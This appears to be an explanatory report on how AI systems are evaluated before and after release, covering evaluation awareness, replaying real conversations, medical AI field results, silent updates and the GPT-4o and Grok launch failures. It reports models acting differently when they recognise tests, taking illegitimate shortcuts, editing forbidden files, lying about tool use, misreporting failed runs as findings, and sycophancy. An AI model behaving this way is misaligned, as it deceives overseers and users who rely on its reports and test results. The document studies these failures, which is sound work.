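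Anthropic suppressed one such direction in one of its models, according to a system card quoted on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so it is unlikely that the researchers had simply disrupted the model.

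This is good evidence that the model's ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable. It is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use, because the direction might also carry other information, such as how formal or risky a request looks. The experiment also requires access to the model's internals.

Anyone can instead test this by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

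Peralice describes the work as very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. However, another observation supports the worry. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other tasks of this kind, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A developer who used only the first kind of task might have concluded that the model was almost always honest.

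In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and all six models did worse in tests than in similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. The correct purpose raised its success rate and an incorrect one lowered it.

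An agent that finds a note forbidding it to edit a file may edit the file anyway if it guesses that the test rewards finishing the job, even though it would have obeyed a real employer. The gap between behavior in tests and in real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose in their reasoning, which fits this explanation. But the tests may also have been harder than the real decisions, since no two situations match exactly.

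peralice's findings may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen. In the added line, peralice mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. If knowing a test's purpose matters more than knowing that it is a test, a developer can't correct a test score by assuming that the model always behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI has started to track this gap in behaviour directly.

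### Making tests harder to recognise

A more direct remedy is to remove the clues that tell a model it is being tested. Ivanov says he made a set of alignment tests, called LURE, that models could not distinguish from data on real use. A test that models can't recognise still has to measure behaviour that matters.

OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in long-running agents, including some that had led it to pause internal use of a new model. It reports that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in production. Most safety tests lack this kind of evidence, though OpenAI doesn't say how large the improvement was. Tests based on past failures may also reveal few new ones.

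A third proposal is to give models less information about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests filtering descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and the research group Geodesic is now running experiments on the idea. Filtering wouldn't remove clues within the test itself, such as an exam-style question.

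### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic test prompts are messages that real users have already sent. In OpenAI's "deployment simulation", a new model writes the next reply in real conversations with its predecessor. The share of replies that an AI grader marks as bad is the forecast of how often the model will reply badly after release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues randomly sampled users' messages from de-identified ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then wrote its replies through software similar to what serves real users. Before grading the replies, the researchers used a program to search them for new kinds of misbehaviour to add to their list. They then kept the grader's instructions unchanged so that they could run the same check on real conversations after release.

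Replayed conversations look real because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation. The copy of GPT-5.2 that recognised nearly every ordinary test classified only 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Metagaming occurred in only 0.076% of replays.

The forecasts varied in quality. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
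|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

The forecast for the rate of lying about tools was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have predicted only a third of the actual rate. But the forecast for invented facts was less accurate than assuming no change, and it got the direction of the change wrong.

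Earlier results from the same study showed that replay predicts the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's usual test, and also estimates their size better. The forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of 9 where it changed less. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates are about to change.

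Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a rough method would produce a high correlation by ranking them correctly.

The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. So they couldn't have fitted either set to the outcomes, but managers deciding on the launch couldn't have used the second set.

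After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues also found an error that had made the usual test look worse than it was. With the error corrected, replay gave the better estimate for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content, down from eight. They caution against treating the corrected comparison as confirmation that replay is better.

Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. When the researchers replayed conversations through the older GPT-5.1, their automated search found calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared with that model. They ran the search after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result doesn't show that replay would catch something rarer or subtler.

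### New tools, new users and rare failures

A replay can only test a new model on situations that came up with an old one. If the travel insurer gives its assistant the power to pay claims, past conversations will include no cases where the assistant could have paid the wrong person. A company launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay.

Replaying conversations is also harder when the agent uses tools, even old ones. The new model may try to delete a file or send a message when its predecessor did not. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool's response. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to online services.

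The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They showed an AI judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. A more capable judge might still have found differences. OpenAI has since used the method before a launch, and its card for GPT-6 Astra has a section forecasting misbehaviour from internal coding work.

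New users are harder to simulate than tools. A better model may attract people with different needs, and a news event can change what people ask about. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, but OpenAI also changed the system's instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations. They also excluded conversations with attached files, so their forecasts would miss problems with files such as photographs of hospital bills.

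Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million replays is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or just under 10%. OpenAI therefore considers ordinary tests better for severe but unlikely risks. But models recognise ordinary tests most easily, so replay leaves the problem of evaluation awareness largely unsolved for these risks.

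The comparison with real use also depends on the grader. The researchers used the same grader before and after release, so any misbehaviour it consistently missed would be absent from both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, and the two would still agree.

Outsiders can check some of this with public data. OpenAI tested five of its models by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases in the published comparison of three GPT-5 models, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer that has records of its customers' conversations could probably get more accurate predictions by replaying those before it switched to a new model.

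## Measurements of systems after release

A company can check its forecast of how a system will behave only after releasing it. Hospitals are good places to do this because staff already record what happens to each patient. Two medical systems show that a developer's accuracy figure can fail to hold in actual use, and that even when it holds, the system can be less useful than it sounds.

### The Epic sepsis model

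Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Developers of sepsis prediction models usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan calculated the AUROC for 38,455 stays at their hospital and got 0.63. At the hospital's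 alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Outside tests have produced values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives some likely reasons for the difference. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score after that order adds little. Epic had also checked the scores against labels that weren't based on clinical signs. Finally, a model that suits one hospital's patients may not suit another's.

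Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic staff told Wong and colleagues that its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, starting right after each switched to it. For each health system, they examined the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

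| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, measurements after release supported the developer's figure. But about seven out of eight patients flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a smaller share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. The thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

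The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, since the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan they made up 30% of the cases, so the alerts would have come in time for only about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). Doctors may not need a model to warn them about someone who arrives that ill, but a hospital that expected to catch 60% of its sepsis cases this way would catch fewer.

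The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

Field measurements can also make a system look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The model would then get credit for predicting cases that its own alerts helped to create. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

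Version 1 also ran silently on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. Hospitals have been slow to act on such findings. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, and 95 used version 2.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. The system had a sensitivity and specificity above 90% on stored photographs of the eye, about as good as specialists. Thailand has few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes. Patients could wait weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could give an answer in minutes.

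*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's introduction at 11 Thai clinics, based on observations of screenings and interviews with nurses. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade. Nurses were photographing patients quickly, often in rooms they couldn't darken.

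The study's rules required anyone with an ungradable image to see a specialist. This was medically cautious, but for some patients it meant a day off work and a long journey, sometimes even though the nurse thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The clinics also had to upload each image over the internet, and when one clinic's connection failed for two hours, it screened 100 people that day instead of 200.

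Suppose the system detects the disease in 90% of the diseased eyes it grades, and rejects images of diseased and healthy eyes equally often. With 21% of photographs rejected, it will detect the disease in 0.79 × 90%, or 71%, of those that show it. The developer's 90% would still be true of gradable images. The original model card format includes questions about cameras and environments, so a card could have warned that lighting matters, but nobody could have known the 21% rejection rate without going to the clinics.

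The researchers changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone asked the patient to travel. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. The laboratory result had been a good guide to how well the system read usable photographs. The problems at the clinics came mostly from the lighting, the internet connection and the referral rule.

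### Grading models on office work

People use general-purpose models for so many tasks that no single field result can show how well they work overall. Researchers have to choose a type of work and grade how well the models do it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, chose the type of work it does itself.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests from October 2026. Models received tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graders judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. They also had similar scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results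 from many benchmarks.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tie at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A buyer who relied on the index to compare the two companies' models would have been about right in October but quite wrong in November.

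Even 82% is a failing score, because someone has to find and fix the errors before Epoch can use the work. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in 14% of attempts. At 65%, it would do so in about 1%. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can have a high average score without finishing any task. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

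Some of the errors would also be hard to notice for a reader who didn't know the work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and other workplaces might rank the models differently. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the averages are skewed toward work that models still can't do.

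### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A hospital or an insurer can compare a developer's results with its own only if both concern the same system. A silent update is a change that affects a released system's behaviour but is not publicly disclosed. The developer might change the model or another part of the system, such as a filter.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such changes from public information. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, change logs and links between safety tests and released versions. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with eight.

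The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documented names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version that went through the safety tests | 1 |
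| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers using the API can choose a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to providing this information, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. However, some of that card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, and customers can't independently confirm that they are using the version Anthropic tested.

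A company can release many versions of a model under one general name. DeepSeek customers who requested "deepseek-chat" received a succession of models, with ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. Abraham and Bucknall studied seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Some hosts quantize models, storing their numbers less precisely to save memory, which can affect their answers. Only Together AI published the precision it used for each model. If the travel insurer bought its model through a host, the developer's system card might describe a slightly different system from the one the insurer used, even on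 the first day.

One researcher did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. More importantly, the study measures what companies disclose, and a company may be serving the same system it tested without publicly linking its tests to its product. The finding that no company provided such a link is fairly secure, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a single one would have disproved it.

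Developers have some good reasons to change a system quietly. A company that discovers a way around its filters will want to close it within hours, and a detailed notice could help attackers. But the company could disclose that it changed the system, and when, without explaining the filter. More exact records are also technically possible for at least some models. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's files, so a customer can later confirm that the version has not changed.

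Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's response depend on what changed. The company would publicly log any change to a filter or an instruction, update its documentation if answers to a fixed set of questions drifted past a threshold, and repeat the safety tests if dangerous abilities or refusals changed substantially. They give thresholds only as illustrations, and they accept that companies might learn to keep the answers to the fixed questions stable while other behaviour drifts.

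The insurer can run a similar check itself by asking the assistant the same questions every week. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, the insurer would expect 20 errors instead of 10 on a set of 500 questions, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would expect 80 errors instead of 40, a difference that would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 comparisons. The insurer should first read its contract, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used against the practice.

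### What companies can learn from monitoring

Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to collect evidence after release on how a system is used, how it fails and what harm it causes. It draws mainly on usage data, application data and incident reports, all of which the insurer's assistant could produce.

| Source | Example | Who usually has it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 40% of conversations are about cancelled flights | The model's developer and the insurer | Whether the answers were right, and what customers did next |
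| Application data | The insurer overturned 3% of the refusals that the assistant recommended | The insurer | Customers who never appealed, and every other company's product |
| Incident reports | A customer complains that she had to pay for an operation abroad | Regulators, public databases and companies | Harm that nobody noticed or reported, and the number of uses without harm |

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that developers collect some information about their models after release but generally don't share it. For example, developers of closed models watch for misuse, but there was little evidence that they published summaries of their findings. Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude were an early exception. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that usage is one of the subjects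 companies disclose least about.

No single organisation has all the information about how a system performs after release. If a travel insurer uses a model to handle claims, the developer may see the insurer's requests without learning whether a traveller got her money. The insurer knows that, but its records contain medical details, and it may not want competitors to learn how often it refuses claims. Pratt and Tanjaya warn that without an agreed division of responsibility, each organisation can blame another for the missing information. Publishing failures can also bring legal trouble and bad publicity, which gives companies a reason to collect less information about them. The problem is worse for open models, whose developers may never see users' requests.

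Privacy is a real obstacle to measuring systems after release, and also a convenient excuse for not doing so. To find out whether an assistant responds well to people in distress, a person or a program has to examine their conversations with it. Removing names does not always hide who they are, since a traveller who describes a rare illness and a particular flight may be easy to identify. Developers can publish totals instead of conversations, and a trusted outside group could inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement. Totals protect users better, but outsiders cannot use them to check how the company classified each case.

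Incident reports usually lack a denominator, which is the number of times people used the system. Suppose the insurer receives 50 complaints about its assistant in January and 100 in June. If monthly conversations rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the complaint rate fell by half. Someone who saw only the number of complaints would think the assistant had become twice as bad.

The number of incidents in public collections can rise for several reasons, which the counts alone can't separate. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses 346 incidents from a public database for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 newly documented ones for the next 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. AI systems may have caused more harm, but people also used them far more, and journalists may have reported more of what went wrong.

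Developers can calculate proper rates for their own products, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. Even these rates measure bad replies rather than harm, because the grader saw the conversation but not what the user did afterwards. To link bad replies to harm, OpenAI would need application data from companies like the insurer.

### Putting the findings back into the documents

Findings from use can improve the next risk assessment only if they reach the people who write it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is an unusually clear example of a document changing after release. When OpenAI launched the model in August 2025, it noted in the card that it was still working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, contains those tests. It compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with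 an update released on 3 October, after OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

The addendum gives the dates of both versions, so a reader knows which systems the results describe. But a reduction of 65% to 80% still leaves 20% to 35% of the unsatisfactory responses, and a reader can't tell from the percentage how many there were. In a blog post the same day, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

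OpenAI released the product in August, updated it seven weeks later, and published the test results more than three weeks after that. Anyone deciding in August whether to recommend the chatbot to a vulnerable person had only the note that better tests were coming.

A behaviour can also return after a developer starts testing for it. OpenAI kept tracking whether its models encouraged emotional reliance, and the rate in real use more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Continued measurement revealed this increase, which a one-off addendum would have missed.

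*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more regular way of updating documents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and it may do so in ways its designers did not expect. A news feed rewarded for clicks may learn to show people whatever makes them angry. Because the effects depend on how people respond, Gilbert and colleagues argued that a description of the model at launch would soon be out of date.

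In a Reward Report, the designers state what the system is optimising, why they chose that measure, what they expect to happen in use and how they will check whether it does. They revise the report as results come in and log the changes. The insurer might write in March that it rewards the assistant for closing conversations quickly and expects no rise in complaints. In June it could record that it had changed the reward because appeals had doubled, as the assistant was ending conversations before customers had explained their claims.

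The format includes predictions that someone can later check. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The samples show that such reports can be written, but not that a busy product team would keep one up to date. Deng and colleagues found that staff already struggle to keep simpler documents up to date.

Developers can also learn from incidents involving other companies' products. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, which compares a description of a new product with past incidents. It suggests the most relevant ones, with a scenario for how something similar could happen again. A developer planning the insurer's assistant might see a case in which another company's chatbot misstated a refund policy. In a test, 21 people familiar with AI considered a broader range of risks and used incidents to justify their judgements.

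An AI judge preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a simpler method in 86% of comparisons. This is weak evidence about safety, because it shows only that the suggested incidents looked relevant to a language model. Nobody has yet checked whether the products went on to have the problems RiskLens suggested.

### Harm before measurement

Monitoring after release, unlike testing beforehand, may detect a harm only after people have suffered it. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly refuses urgent treatment in one of every 10,000 conversations, one in 100 of the affected customers reports it, and the insurer investigates after five reports. By then, the assistant can be expected to have had about 5 million conversations and wrongly refused treatment to about 500 people. If one in ten affected customers reported it, the insurer would investigate after about 50 wrongful refusals.

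A company can limit the harm by releasing a system to a small group first, but it will also learn less. In 10,000 conversations, the insurer would expect only one wrong refusal and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. A small release is best for finding common problems, such as the ungradable photographs in Thailand, which the clinics could have discovered in a few days.

A company can collect realistic evidence about some systems before anyone depends on them. A hospital can run a new sepsis model silently, calculating scores for real patients without showing doctors the results, and later compare the scores with what happened. This also prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model this way, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. The method is less suitable for the insurer's assistant,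 because a silent assistant can draft a reply to a customer's first message, but the insurer can't learn how the customer would have answered it.

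## Launches that went wrong, and launches that review changed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By 27 April it had concluded that the updated model was behaving badly, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The company had tested the update in several ways, including on real users, and later published what the tests had found. Few developers have explained a failed launch in as much detail.

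### Four checks on the GPT-4o update

The fault was sycophancy, or trying too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed separately. One of them added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward that the model learned to increase during reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. If the travel insurer trained its assistant on customers' ratings, the assistant might learn to tell customers that their claims were covered, because they would rate that answer highly before they found out that the insurer had refused the claim.

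OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main part of the reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but testing changes separately can miss small effects that add up. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are sycophantic, and each of three changes raises the share by two percentage points. If testers compare 1,000 replies with a change and 1,000 without it, a difference of less than about 2.7 points could easily be chance, so each change would probably pass. A model with all three changes would be sycophantic in 16% of its replies, and the same test would almost certainly detect the increase.

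OpenAI did test the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers said that something felt slightly off |
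| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, mainly to track its progress over time. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it.

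The trial with real users was the most realistic of the four checks but also the most misleading. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. High ratings in the trial showed that the training had raised ratings, but they were weak evidence that the answers had improved.

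### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update that had good test results but made some testers uneasy. Some testers worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem during the hands-on testing. The company launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. OpenAI does not report how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. A complaint is a good reason to wait if testers complain about one in twenty good updates, but little reason if they complain about half of them. Still, OpenAI could have delayed a change in personality for a week with little harm while the testers worked out what was bothering them, whereas a mistake would reach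 a very large audience. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account of the same failure, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

The company also released the update too quickly to learn much during the rollout, which began on a Thursday and finished the next day. It then spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By the time it saw the problem clearly, on Sunday, everyone had the new version. Staff changed the model's written instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

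Monitoring after release let OpenAI correct the fault within days, partly because the fault was easy to notice. If the update had reinforced the delusions of a few isolated people and left everyone else's conversations unchanged, OpenAI would probably not have found the problem from two days of feedback.

OpenAI did not announce the April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It describes its safety tests in system cards for big new launches. The original GPT-4o card contained nothing about how the April version differed from the model it described.

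### New rules for launches

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them exactly or user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, invite volunteers to try some models before release, and publish known limitations with smaller updates.

The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Under the old process, reviewers followed the metrics despite testers' unease. The new rule allows that unease to block a launch even when the metrics are good, but OpenAI didn't specify how much unease would be enough. Managers could consider the testers' doubts, launch anyway and still comply with the rule.

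The second promise is easier to check, though a test only protects users if a bad result has consequences. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes a sycophancy test in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 7%. The two versions of Grok 4.1 had rates of 19% and 23%, and xAI released both. In the card's text, xAI wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but readers who skipped the tables would not have known that the rate was more than twice Grok 4's.

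### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok also answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X, through the account @grok. At about 11 pm Californian time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplied the account's instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then switched the replies off.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. Staff removed parts of the text and watched what changed to find out which lines were responsible. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. Together they led Grok to echo any extremist views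 already in the conversation. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

Staff could have run much the same experiments before the update, using a few dozen threads that contained hateful posts. The passages that Engadget quotes don't mention any such test. The word "unexpectedly" suggests that nobody thought to test the instructions because nobody knew they had changed. A program that compared the old and new instructions before each update would have caught the change.

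xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, but a card could not have warned anyone of the failure, which happened a day before the launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company claimed to have tested the model internally. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, has results for the web version and the API but none for the @grok replies that had gone wrong. The card's closest test compares the tone of answers to paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a model could do well on it and still repeat a user's praise of Hitler.

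The card does contain good evidence about the cause of the failure. xAI reports that adding its refusal policy to Grok 4's instructions greatly reduced harmful answers. A few lines of instructions can therefore make a model much safer or much less safe, so changes to the instructions need testing as much as changes to the model do.

Some people doubted that the instructions were the whole explanation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that the instructions xAI had already published did not include the lines it blamed, so outsiders could not have spotted them. He also relayed Ian Bicking's argument that no such change would push other companies' models into Nazism, so the model itself must have been poorly protected. If Bicking is right, testing the model under hostile instructions would have exposed the weakness long before July.

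A listing in Microsoft's catalogue lends his view some support, although it covers Grok 4, a later model than the one that failed. In *Grok 4*, Microsoft tells customers that it found the model "less aligned" than others it had tested and sells directly, and warns of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety benchmarks. Microsoft still included Grok 4 in the catalogue, but its review gave buyers a comparison with other models that xAI's card lacked. In the card, xAI rated the overall risk as low and reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful chat requests but accepted 14% of the malicious tasks in a test of agents.

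The low rates for chat requests were also less informative than they appeared. xAI described testing refusals in six languages in the Grok 4 card. Three months later, it disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that a settings mistake had limited the earlier results to English. Readers of the first card could not have known this, and xAI's staff noticed it only while evaluating Grok 4.1.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

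In late December 2025, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter photos on the site with Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported early complaints that people were using it to undress women and children. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days, about 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million, using a statistical model and a broader definition that included men and children.

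In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that the restriction applied to paying subscribers too.

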